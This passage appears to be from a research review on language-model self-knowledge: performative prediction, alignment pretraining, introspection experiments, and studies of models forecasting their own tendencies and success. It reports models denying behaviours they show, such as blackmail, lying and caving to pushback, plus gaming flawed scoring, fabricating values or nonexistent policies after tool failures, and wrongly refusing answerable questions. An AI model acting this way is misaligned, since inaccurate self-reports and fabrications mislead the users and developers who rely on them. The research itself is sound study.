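| Announced probability | Real probability | Expected squared error |
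|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

We can't choose between the first three rows by accuracy alone. If the newspaper repeatedly corrects its announcement to match the real probability, the result depends on the first announcement. Announcements that start below 0.6 approach 0.1, those that start above 0.6 approach 0.9, and those that start at exactly 0.6 stay there.

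The result is different if the system chooses the announcement with the lowest expected error, taking its own influence into account. It then chooses the last row and announces that a run is certain. This is an exaggeration, and it causes a run that an announcement of 0.1 would probably have prevented. Squared error is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that it rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence, but here it rewards making the outcome easy to predict.

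Oesterheld and colleagues show that this problem also arises outside bank runs. If readers' responses vary smoothly and satisfy some mild conditions, a best-scoring announcement strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never correct. For two outcomes, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring announcement as close to a correct one as desired, but it then penalizes mistakes far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee such closeness.

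One remedy is to train the system to adjust its announcement at each step as if the outcome's probability were fixed. The new announcement takes effect only after the adjustment. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* shows that this training leads to correct announcements. The system then has no incentive to prefer one correct announcement over another, but it could still end up at 0.9. The same post therefore argues that the safest systems predict only what they cannot influence.

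A designer could also fix a rule in advance, such as "announce the lowest correct probability of a run". This takes the choice away from the system, but the designer then has to know which outcome is better for the bank's customers.

### Descriptions that language models learn to fit

When a language model learns to predict a fixed collection of text, its predictions cannot change that text. *Joint Scoring Rules* conjectures that a model might still come to choose predictions for their effects in one of two ways. It might learn to search for the prediction with the best expected score, or habits it learned from historical data might generalise in this way once its predictions do affect events.

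Experiments suggest a more direct effect, in which text about AI systems shapes the systems trained on it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions) made the models behave worse. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

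Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling alignment. On the graph, this is the case where real behaviour rises with described behaviour, so a correct description must exist if the trend holds throughout. The experiment does not identify that description. It shows that descriptions shift behaviour towards what they describe, but it does not show that the resulting models behave as the documents say. A score of 9% is still some way from an AI that always behaves well.

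Training a model on accurate information about itself can also make that information out of date. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour to teach them to predict it. The models learned some narrow self-predictions, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting. A record made before training describes the trained model only if it is still true after the model has learned it, so an accurate record would again have to be a fixed point.

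One could record the new behaviour, train again and hope that the changes die out, as they did for the assistant that tends to act against its announcement. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) studies similar repeated training, including language-model systems whose updates change their own future training data, and treats performative stability as a sensible target. But a model can be stable and still behave badly, just as the newspaper can settle on a correct forecast of 0.9.

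## How well language models describe their own behaviour

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities it learned from examples. If a user asks whether it changes correct answers when someone disagrees, it generates the reply the same way it answers any other question, and that process doesn't guarantee that the reply is true.

We can therefore treat a self-description as a prediction and check it by comparing the model's answers about its behaviour with what it does. Consistency in this sense means that the answers match the behaviour, whereas the theorems are about whether statements agree with each other. A model that answers "I never give in to pressure" in fifty different phrasings has not contradicted itself, but its answers are false if it gives in to every third user.

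Blandfort and Pawar measured how well models' predictions of their own behaviour agreed with each other and with what the models did. They asked models repeatedly for these predictions and compared one half of the answers with the other half. The answers were very stable, with a reliability between 0.8 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The average correlation between such predictions and the models' behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation.

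Even an accurate self-description may be weak evidence that a model has privileged access to itself, meaning information about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. Anyone can predict that a commercial assistant will refuse to help build a bomb, without consulting the assistant. To show privileged access, a researcher has to compare the model's predictions with an outsider's, and the main disputes in this field are about which outsider makes a fair comparison.

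### Predicting an answer without giving it

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an early attempt, *Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine and colleagues, 2024), which tested what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, predicted their own outputs somewhat well. But when two rules fitted a situation equally well and the models had to predict which one they would follow, they did barely better than chance. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with an outsider's.

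Suppose a model continues "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask it what the second character of its response to this prompt would be. The correct answer is "u". They ask for a property of the response because the model could otherwise ignore the question and simply complete the prompt. The model must answer without first writing out any reasoning. Its prediction cannot change the response, which belongs to another conversation, so every question has a correct answer, unlike a question whose answer becomes false when the system gives it.

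The main experiment compares two models, here Llama 3.1 70B from Meta and GPT-4o from OpenAI:

1. Fine-tune Llama, that is, train it further, on 30,000 questions about its own outputs, with the correct answers.
2. This training slightly changes Llama's behaviour, so record its outputs again.
3. Fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about the new Llama's outputs.
4. Ask both to predict Llama's outputs on kinds of prompts that neither saw in training.
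5. Repeat everything with the roles reversed.

| Target of the predictions | Correct when the target predicts itself | Correct when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

If general ability decided the outcome, GPT-4o, the more capable model, should have predicted Llama's outputs better than Llama did, but it predicted them less well. More examples would not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The ability to predict oneself did need training. Before training, GPT-4o predicted only 32.6% of its own outputs, about as well as always guessing the most common answer. In the older GPT-3.5, the advantage of predicting oneself was less than one percentage point.

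Binder and colleagues added two tests to check that the models had not just memorised facts about themselves. In the first, models had to predict the probabilities of properties of their own outputs. If a model outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% when asked for an animal, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". On prompts of this kind, the average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points after training on the model's own behaviour, but only to 21.3 after training on another model's. The training examples contained only the most likely output for each prompt, so they did not show how often the model gave each output.

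The second test used the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself, fine-tuned further on 1,000 outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples changed its behaviour, but none asked it to predict anything. On prompts where its output had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had been relying on a memorised self-description, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

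"Looking Inward: Language Models Can Learn About Themselves by Introspection" concludes that the models tested have privileged access to facts about themselves. By its definition, a model learns a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not. The paper's tentative explanation is that the model simulates itself. If a model is asked for the second letter of the response it would give, and that response is "Fuji", some layers would work out "Fuji" and later layers would extract the "u". This would all happen within one forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces a token.

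Self-simulation would also explain the failures. Trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the length of their response, the main character of a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review they would write. Writing a story takes hundreds of forward passes, but the model has to predict the main character after one. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they themselves would change an answer after a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Training on short outputs also brought no general improvement on the tests by Laine and colleagues.

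Binder and colleagues concede that the tasks on which self-prediction succeeded have no practical use, because it is easier to give the model the prompt and see what it outputs. Self-description would be valuable for situations that nobody can set up as a test, but those tend to involve the long outputs and general tendencies on which self-prediction failed.

### Whether similarity explains the advantage

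If models are best at predicting the models most similar to them, Llama will predict Llama's behaviour better than GPT-4o will, even if Llama has no special access to facts about itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore compared models with very similar ones, including versions of the same model trained from different random seeds.

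They measured a model's preference between two sentences in two ways. The direct way uses the probabilities that the model gives to the sentences themselves:

direct preference = log P("The keys are here") − log P("The keys is here")

The other way is to ask the model which of two sentences, labelled 1 and 2, is better English, and compare the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". Song and colleagues correlated each model's replies with the direct preferences of every model, including its own. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its replies should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

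Researchers tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. A model's replies matched the preferences of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own preferences no better than similarity alone would predict. On grammar, the match was slightly worse than predicted. All the correlations were low, at 0.25 or less. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word for a text, gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, so that two models could not agree merely because both knew the right answer.

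This contradicts Binder and colleagues less directly than it may seem, because Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and without it Binder's models were also poor at predicting themselves. Song and colleagues also asked about English, not about the model. A model can correctly answer "Which is the better sentence?" without using its own probabilities. When asked, the largest models chose the grammatical sentence more often than they assigned it the higher probability, so their replies must have drawn on something else. The experiment is good evidence that replies about grammar do not report a model's probabilities, but weaker evidence about what happens when someone asks a model about itself.

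Their criticism of the earlier design is harder to answer. Binder and colleagues gave the two predictors matching training data, but one predictor was more similar to the target than the other. Fine-tuning a near-twin of Llama on Llama's outputs and testing whether it predicts them as well as Llama does would separate the two explanations, but neither group ran this experiment.

The test with changed behaviour does not settle the question, because similarity can also explain its result. If a model answers a question about its hypothetical output by running the prompt through its own network, a change in the network changes both the output and the prediction. Lindsey accepts this reading. Models predict themselves better than other models predict them because they can use their own learned concepts, but that does not mean they have any representation of how they work. Whether this counts as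 privileged access depends on which other model is used for comparison, since GPT-4o cannot run Llama's network but a model nearly identical to Llama comes close to doing so.

### Tendencies that nobody described

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to behave in a particular way without naming the behaviour. According to Song and colleagues' account of this work, models fine-tuned on insecure code later output statements such as "The code I write is insecure". Lindsey describes another case, in which models that had learned to make risky choices called themselves risk-seeking when asked how they decide between two lotteries.

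Song and colleagues suggest that the original training text may have linked insecure code with remarks about insecure code, so that fine-tuning on the code made the remarks more likely. A later experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey also reports, makes this less plausible as a general explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version to make decisions using random weights for the attributes of each option. In choosing a flat, for example, price might count three times as much as size. The models could then state the weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, the original training text could not have linked them with those choices.

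But an outsider who read the fine-tuning examples could also work out the weights, or see that the code was insecure. Binder and colleagues' definition excludes facts that follow from the training data. They call such cases "out-of-context reasoning", in which a model combines pieces of its training data without writing the steps down. These experiments therefore show that a model's self-description can follow a change in its behaviour without anyone supplying the description, but not that the model has information that an observer with the data would lack. Such self-descriptions would still help a user who suspects a hidden tendency and has no access to the training data.

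Wang and colleagues produced the risk-seeking tendency with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the model's activations (the numbers each layer computes as it processes text). Models trained this way still described themselves as risk-seeking. Lindsey draws a stronger conclusion from this work, which suggests that the description came at least partly from the model's internal state.

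### Inserting a concept into the activations

Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, tested this by changing a model's internal state and observing whether its reports changed too. For a report to count as introspective, Lindsey requires that it be accurate, that it depend causally on the state it describes, and that the model not arrive at it by reading its own earlier output. The model must also have registered the state in some form before putting it into words, though the experiments support this last condition only indirectly. The main one works as follows:

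1. Record the activations just before the model replies to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for the same request about other words. The difference is a vector that stands for bread.
2. Explain to the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the vector to the activations of one layer while the model reads the question and replies.
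4. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injected thought, identifies it correctly, and reports it before mentioning the word.

The order in step 4 matters because an injected concept tends to show up in the text. In one trial with the vector for amphitheatres, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and then said it had detected a thought about them. The trial did not count because the model could have inferred the concept from its own words.

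Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and in the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. The released Claude models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A "yes" is therefore much more informative than a "no". If half of all trials contained an injection and the model noticed a fifth of them, a "no" would lower the chance of an injection only from 50% to about 44%.

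To test whether the vectors just pushed the model towards saying yes, Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions whose normal answer is no. The rate of yes answers did not rise. Lindsey also checked whether the model was claiming detections as an excuse to talk about bread, by telling it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It could then talk about bread either way, and the success rate was still 18%.

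The explanation in step 2 mattered a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept. Models that had not yet been trained as assistants gave many false alarms and did no better with an injection than without. Some models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also reported thoughts that nobody had injected.

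Another experiment shows that a report can depend on the internal state and still be false. Lindsey forced the model to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. If Lindsey had added the vector for "bread" to the activations before the forced reply, the model more often said it had intended the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Adding the vector after the reply had no such effect. The model's answer evidently depended on its earlier activations and not just the text, which is why it wrongly said it had intended a word that Lindsey had chosen.

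Lindsey reserves "introspection" for access to current internal states and prefers "self-modelling" for claims about how a model would respond to some prompt. The two can occur separately. In earlier work, Lindsey and others found that models appear to use one mechanism to judge whether they know of a person and another to retrieve facts about that person. A model can thus say "I don't know who that is" without inspecting its own attempt to remember.

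The injection experiments used only a few prompts and put models in a situation that never occurs in training or use. They also tested only Claude models, which differ from one another in many uncontrolled ways. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable, did best, but among the others performance was not closely related to capability. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites follow-up papers including *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* and *Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check*.

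### Predicting tendencies across many situations

Developers mostly want to know about tendencies, such as how often a model will lie under pressure or misuse a tool. Blandfort and Pawar tested how well nine base models from six companies describe their own tendencies. They ran the three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in all. Nine evaluations measured behaviour such as giving in to pushback, discriminating between applicants, exploiting a flawed scoring system, lying, and blackmail.

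Each evaluation covers many conditions. In the pushback evaluation, a condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject when the user objects. The model predicts its rate for every condition, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. The score shows whether the model can tell in which subjects it is more likely to give in, even if all its predictions are too low. The table gives averages over models and evaluations.

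| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model (Claude Sonnet 4), given the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
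| The model on AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| The other models on themselves, given the same questions (average) | 0.35 |
| The other models' measured behaviour (average) | 0.53 |

Models predicted their own behaviour better when given more information, but not when asked about themselves specifically. When a model saw the exact questions, it predicted its own behaviour about as well if the researchers asked what capable AI agents in general would do. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. The average of the other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better still, though averaging many answers reduces noise. A fairer comparison pairs each model's answers with the behaviour of one model at a time. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with that of the others.

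The bottom row is the cross-model baseline, which involves no questions to the model at all. It is not a standard that self-description has to beat. Blandfort and Pawar use it to estimate how much of a behaviour is specific to one model. If r is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements, the specific share is

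1 − (r/c)²

For example, with r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the share is about 0.56. For accuracy on exam questions, it was about 0.04 because models find the same subjects hard, so a self-description could add almost nothing. In a test where the model acts as an airline's booking agent and customers press it to break the rules, the share was about 0.97. Self-knowledge could have added the most here, but self-predictions correlated with behaviour at only 0.01 when made from a description and 0.11 when the model could see the opening of each case. The airline evidence is thin because it rests on seven test conditions and requires the model to foresee a long conversation.

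Beyond the baseline, self-predictions based on the exact questions contributed a little, with a correlation of 0.12. Some of this could come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge. Predictions based on descriptions contributed nothing detectable.

Naming the model changed the predicted rates. For harmful behaviours, models given a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They predicted higher exam accuracy for themselves, however, so they were not just giving lower numbers whenever a question was about them. On an evaluation of misuse under pressure, every model predicted a rate of nearly zero in every condition, and the predictions were on average 42 percentage points too low. On scenarios involving blackmail and similar acts, the predictions stayed near zero even when the models were shown the complete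 scenario.

Models that deny they would do something might be hiding knowledge that training has taught them not to express. Blandfort and Pawar tried a technique from opinion surveys, in which respondents state only how many items on a list apply to them, without saying which. The answers still bore no relation to behaviour. Other rewordings stopped individual models from denying the behaviour, but none worked across the group. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their methods cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. In either case, "I would not do that" should not reassure a developer. They recommend measuring a closely related model or asking what AI agents in general would do when direct testing is impossible.

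More capable models were not detectably better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' predictions from a description were better than the smaller models' by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which leaves room for a modest improvement. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to describe themselves better, but chance could easily produce a pattern of that size in so small a group. In some evaluations, the frontier models also behaved well so consistently that there was no variation to predict. Where reasoning improved predictions, it also improved those about AI agents in general.

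The negative results are more credible because Blandfort and Pawar wrote down thirteen predictions before scoring the final test data. Nine held as stated, one held in part and three failed, including the prediction that the study could rule out even a small advantage for frontier models.

### How both results can be true

An injected concept is present in a model's activations when the researcher asks about it, whereas how often the model gives in to pushback is a fact about thousands of conversations it cannot see. Similarly, a person can notice a tune in her head without knowing how often she interrupts people. Claude Opus 4.1 could therefore detect an injected concept a fifth of the time and still be no better than an outsider at describing its own habits. The two studies also tested different models, so the success of the most capable Claude models in one does not conflict with the lack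 of a trend in the other.

Binder's task lies in between, since it concerns a single response that the model can compute when asked. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training with four newer models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its own responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and that of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the correlation between the models' actual tendencies and their descriptions of them rose only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen. This confirms that training improves self-prediction for single prompts, but not whether a nearly identical model with the same training would predict the responses as well.

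One hypothesis is that the information about a single response is already in the activations of the forward pass that produces it, so training only has to connect that information to the answer. A rate across situations depends on how the network responds to each one, and no single forward pass contains it. Training can therefore at most teach the model to associate a type of question with a number. This would explain why gains are limited to the behaviours and question types in the training data.

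A side result from Blandfort and Pawar suggests how a model can use its own processing without knowing anything about itself. They showed models exam questions and asked how another, named model would score. The predictions fitted the predicting model's own scores (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). The models seem to have worked through the questions themselves and reported the outcome as the other model's. This result comes from their development data, and a related pattern did not hold up on the final test data.

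The models in *Tell Me About Yourself* seem to be an exception, because they correctly described a tendency across situations, being risk-seeking. The steering-vector experiment suggests a reason. If a single vector can produce the tendency, that vector is also present when someone asks the model about itself, and the description can depend on it much as it depends on an injected concept. Ordinary tendencies may not be represented so compactly. The models' risk-seeking was also strong and uniform enough to describe with one label, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked models to distinguish the situations in which they behave better or worse.

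Nobody has yet tested this account directly. Blandfort and Pawar propose training a simple linear predictor on an open model's activations as it answers questions, to see whether the predictor can recover the model's own rates. If it can, the information is present but the model does not report it, which further training might correct. If it cannot, the model would have to get the information from somewhere else, such as a stored record of its past behaviour. In their experiments, another model given such a record predicted the behaviour at least as well as the model itself did.

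## What language models say they can do

Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked models about tendencies, such as how often they would give in to pushback. Someone about to give a model a task needs to know whether the model can do it. We can write the answer with another self-predicate, Can, which applies to the name of a task, as in Can("fix this bug"). This predicate seldom leads to paradox, because whether a bug gets fixed rarely depends on what the model said about it beforehand. But "can" leaves out most of what the person needs to know.

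### What "I can" leaves out

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen models 26 long engineering tasks, with eight attempts at each. In one task, the model designs an electric aircraft, which a simulator then flies. Only one of the 112 designs earned full marks, and it came from Claude Fable 5.2. That model can therefore design such an aircraft if one success in eight attempts is enough, but not reliably enough for a user who needs the next attempt to work.

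Both answers become precise once we write out the missing conditions:

Can(x, T, b, p): with tools T and budget b, the model completes task x with probability at least p

Claude Fable 5.2's eight attempts suggest that the claim about it holds for p = 0.1 and fails for p = 0.5. A model that uses the short form Can(x) for both values of p may affirm and deny the same ability in one conversation. The two statements contradict each other only in form, and stating the conditions removes the conflict. Unlike resolving the liar sentence, this doesn't require restricting the language or weakening "true".

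A time limit can affect a model's score even when the model does not reach it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher (out of 100) on the aircraft task when its instructions gave it eight hours instead of four, although no run reached its limit. A claim such as "I can do tasks of this kind" can also be too broad, because it may be true of short tasks and false of long ones. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), GPT-5-mini completed 93% of the shortest embodied tasks, which involve acting in a physical environment, and 7% of the longest.

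Some such pairs of claims still contradict each other when their conditions are stated. *The Polite Liar* (2025) quotes a conversation in which a commercial model gave the current time in Tokyo to the minute. When the user objected that it had no real-time access, the model agreed and said it could not provide the time. If it had no clock, its first answer implied an ability it did not have in any sense of "can".

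*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a question that they would get wrong, and to supply the correct answer. A model could do this even though it knows the answer when it writes the question. For example, it could multiply two large primes and ask for a digit of each factor. In a new conversation, without its notes, it would have to factor the product, which is much harder than multiplying. None of the models tried anything like this, and nearly all wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew.

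### Calibration and discrimination

To test a claim of ability, a researcher can fix the tools and the budget, ask the model for its probability of success, and then have it attempt the task. A single task reveals little, because a model that said 80% and failed may have been right to say 80%. Suppose instead that a model gives estimates for 100 tasks:

| Stated probability of success | Tasks | Tasks solved |
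|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 |
| 70% | 50 | 10 |

Suppose a model estimates its chance of solving each of 100 tasks. Its estimates average 80%, but it solves only 50 tasks, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The model is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match the observed rates. Researchers often report the expected calibration error, which groups similar estimates and averages the gaps between the stated and observed rates. If this model's estimates fall into two equal groups with gaps of 10 and 50 points, the error is 0.30.

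Yet the estimates rank the tasks well. Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to the tasks one will solve. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one, with ties counted as half. In the example, the solved task has the higher estimate with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the two tie with probability 0.32, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80. A model that gave an estimate of 50% for every task would have no calibration error, but its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

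Poor calibration is easier to correct. A user who has the table can read "90%" as 80% and "70%" as 20%, as long as new tasks resemble the old ones. But this correction can't distinguish between two tasks that received the same estimate.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied two estimates a model can make. P(True) is the probability it assigns to an answer it has proposed being correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability it assigns to being able to answer a question, without reference to any proposed answer. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. Models could also learn to predict P(IK), and this ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, though they were poorly calibrated on them. P(IK) rose when the prompt contained a relevant source or a hint,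 as it should, because both change what the model can answer.

### Estimates made before the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. They turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before predicting its result. The prompt warned that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. All the models still overestimated their success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking. The Claude family was the only one in which more capable models were less overconfident and better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail.

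In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract or accept it and write a program, which earned $1 if correct and lost $1 if incorrect. With a chance p of success, accepting a contract is worth 2p − 1 dollars on average. A model that estimates 70% when its real chance is 40% expects to gain 40 cents per contract but loses 20 on average. The researchers arranged the contracts so that half were too hard for the model, and accepting all of them would therefore earn nothing on average.

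Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses to accept fewer contracts. By the fifth, it accepted only about half of those offered, and its profits rose, although it had not become better at telling feasible contracts from infeasible ones. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many it accepted and made almost no profit. After repeated failures, every model still expected to succeed on more than half of the tasks. The models' decisions were nearly rational given their own estimates, so the losses came mainly from errors in those estimates. This also suggests that the stated probabilities are meaningful, since they predict what the models choose to do.

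Later models also overestimate how well they will do. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success before they began tasks that require typing commands into a terminal. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On harder tasks, all the models lowered their estimates, but their success rates fell further, and these two models' gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

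### Whether estimates improve during the work

An agent, meaning a model that works through a task by calling tools, learns about the task as it goes. Barkan and colleagues tested whether this improves its estimates of its chance of success, by asking ten models for a new estimate after every tool call on about 500 software repairs. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made their estimates better at separating those tasks from the ones they would fail. But their confidence also rose slowly on the tasks they went on to fail, and the improvement disappeared. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better after submitting their work than at the first step. Models with hidden reasoning did no better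 than those without.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder repairs and a different design, in which a second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. The second agent could inspect files but not run tests. This design measures what a model can infer about an agent like itself and does not test for privileged access. The agents solved 35% of the tasks with GPT-5.2-Codex, 22% with Gemini 3 Pro and 27% with Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives overconfidence in percentage points, with the AUROC in brackets.

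| When the second agent gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | +35 (0.62) | +77 (0.53) | +37 (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | +32 (0.53) | +65 (0.49) | +31 (0.62) |
| Three quarters of the way through | +12 (0.53) | +45 (0.64) | −10 (0.52) |
| After reading the finished repair | +39 (0.58) | +55 (0.51) | +34 (0.55) |
| After looking for bugs in it | +26 (0.55) | +40 (0.57) | +20 (0.64) |

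Confidence fell during the work, but it fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. The lower estimates were closer to the true success rates but not much better at identifying which runs would fail. Claude's estimates became too low. With only 100 tasks, most of the differences in AUROC could be due to chance.

The two studies differ on which way confidence moves. Barkan and colleagues asked the model that was doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues showed an unfinished run to a fresh agent and asked it to consider signs of confusion. That prompt may have encouraged doubt. The models and tasks also differed, so the difference in results remains unexplained.

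Reading a finished repair can make an agent overconfident that it works. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because it saw that the repair depended on the exact name of a browser setting, which it could not look up. The finished repair looked plausible and the estimate rose to 82%, but the repair failed. Asking the agent to look for bugs can counteract this. Another failed repair added a field to a program's search request. An ordinary review gave it an 85% chance of working, but the agent looking for bugs gave it 25% because it noticed that another part of the program would drop the field from the output.

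For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the search for bugs lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs about equally. Rescaling the ordinary reviews reduced the calibration error to 0.01, while the search for bugs left it at 0.30. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for bad repairs than for good ones, which suggests that the search added some information, but neither difference was statistically significant.

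Cole and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models on tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours. Each model read the log of its own run and forecast its score on hidden test cases. All fourteen models overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average. They also gave ranges that should have contained the score 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it in 55% of runs. In 44% of runs, the score was below the range.

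The models' main mistake was expecting the hidden cases to resemble the practice cases. Their work scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases, but they had forecast a drop of only 5.5 points. In half of the runs, the agent had mentioned the risk that its work would not carry over to the hidden cases, yet the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated. The forecasts were better at ranking attempts than at predicting scores. Using them to choose among a model's eight attempts achieved 41% of the improvement possible from picking the best attempt in hindsight.

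These figures probably overstate how overconfident models are on everyday work. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which leading models already did well, and someone with reasonable expectations about engineering tasks in general will be too optimistic about tasks selected for their difficulty. But selection cannot explain all of the overconfidence, because each model made its forecast after doing the work, when it had a full record of its run.

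### Where claims of ability come from

Developers collect most of a model's training text before the model exists, so that text describes earlier AI systems. If much of it says that language models cannot search the web, a model with a search tool may deny that it can search. The exam results from Blandfort and Pawar fit this explanation. Models' predictions of their own accuracy correlated with the results at 0.06 when based on a description and 0.43 when based on the exact questions. For predictions about AI agents in general, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.40. But the experiment does not show where the models got their general picture of AI systems.

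Later training may have the opposite effect and lead models to overstate what they can do. *The Polite Liar* argues that human ratings reward a confident style over well-founded answers, so models learn to answer when they should abstain. This would explain the inflated estimates, but the studies that asked models to predict their own success did not test it.

The system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and often a list of tools, is more current than the training text, but models can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, first without tools and then with a tool that was related to the topic but didn't help answer the question. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, could identify an anemometer without tools, but when it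 had a weather lookup tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Its correct answers fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, though it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases.

Models also lost answers without falsely denying an ability. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, called the useless tool in 76% of cases. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast lost almost no answers. Paturi and colleagues then added a short instruction explaining that tools are optional and do not limit what the model may answer. Llama's correct answers rose from 38% to 83.6%, and Flash-Lite's from 23.4% to 64.4%. But the instruction also reduced how often GPT-OSS 20B used a tool when it needed one, from 94.4% to 72.4%.

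When a tool fails, a model may give a false excuse. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) made models call tools that returned unusable results. In 14.1% of responses, the model either stated a value that the result did not support or declined, citing a nonexistent policy or limit on its abilities. This never happened when the tool openly reported an error. The rate reached 45.3% when the tool reported success but returned an unusable value, such as an empty or corrupted one. Developers can therefore prevent some false claims about ability by having tools report failures clearly.

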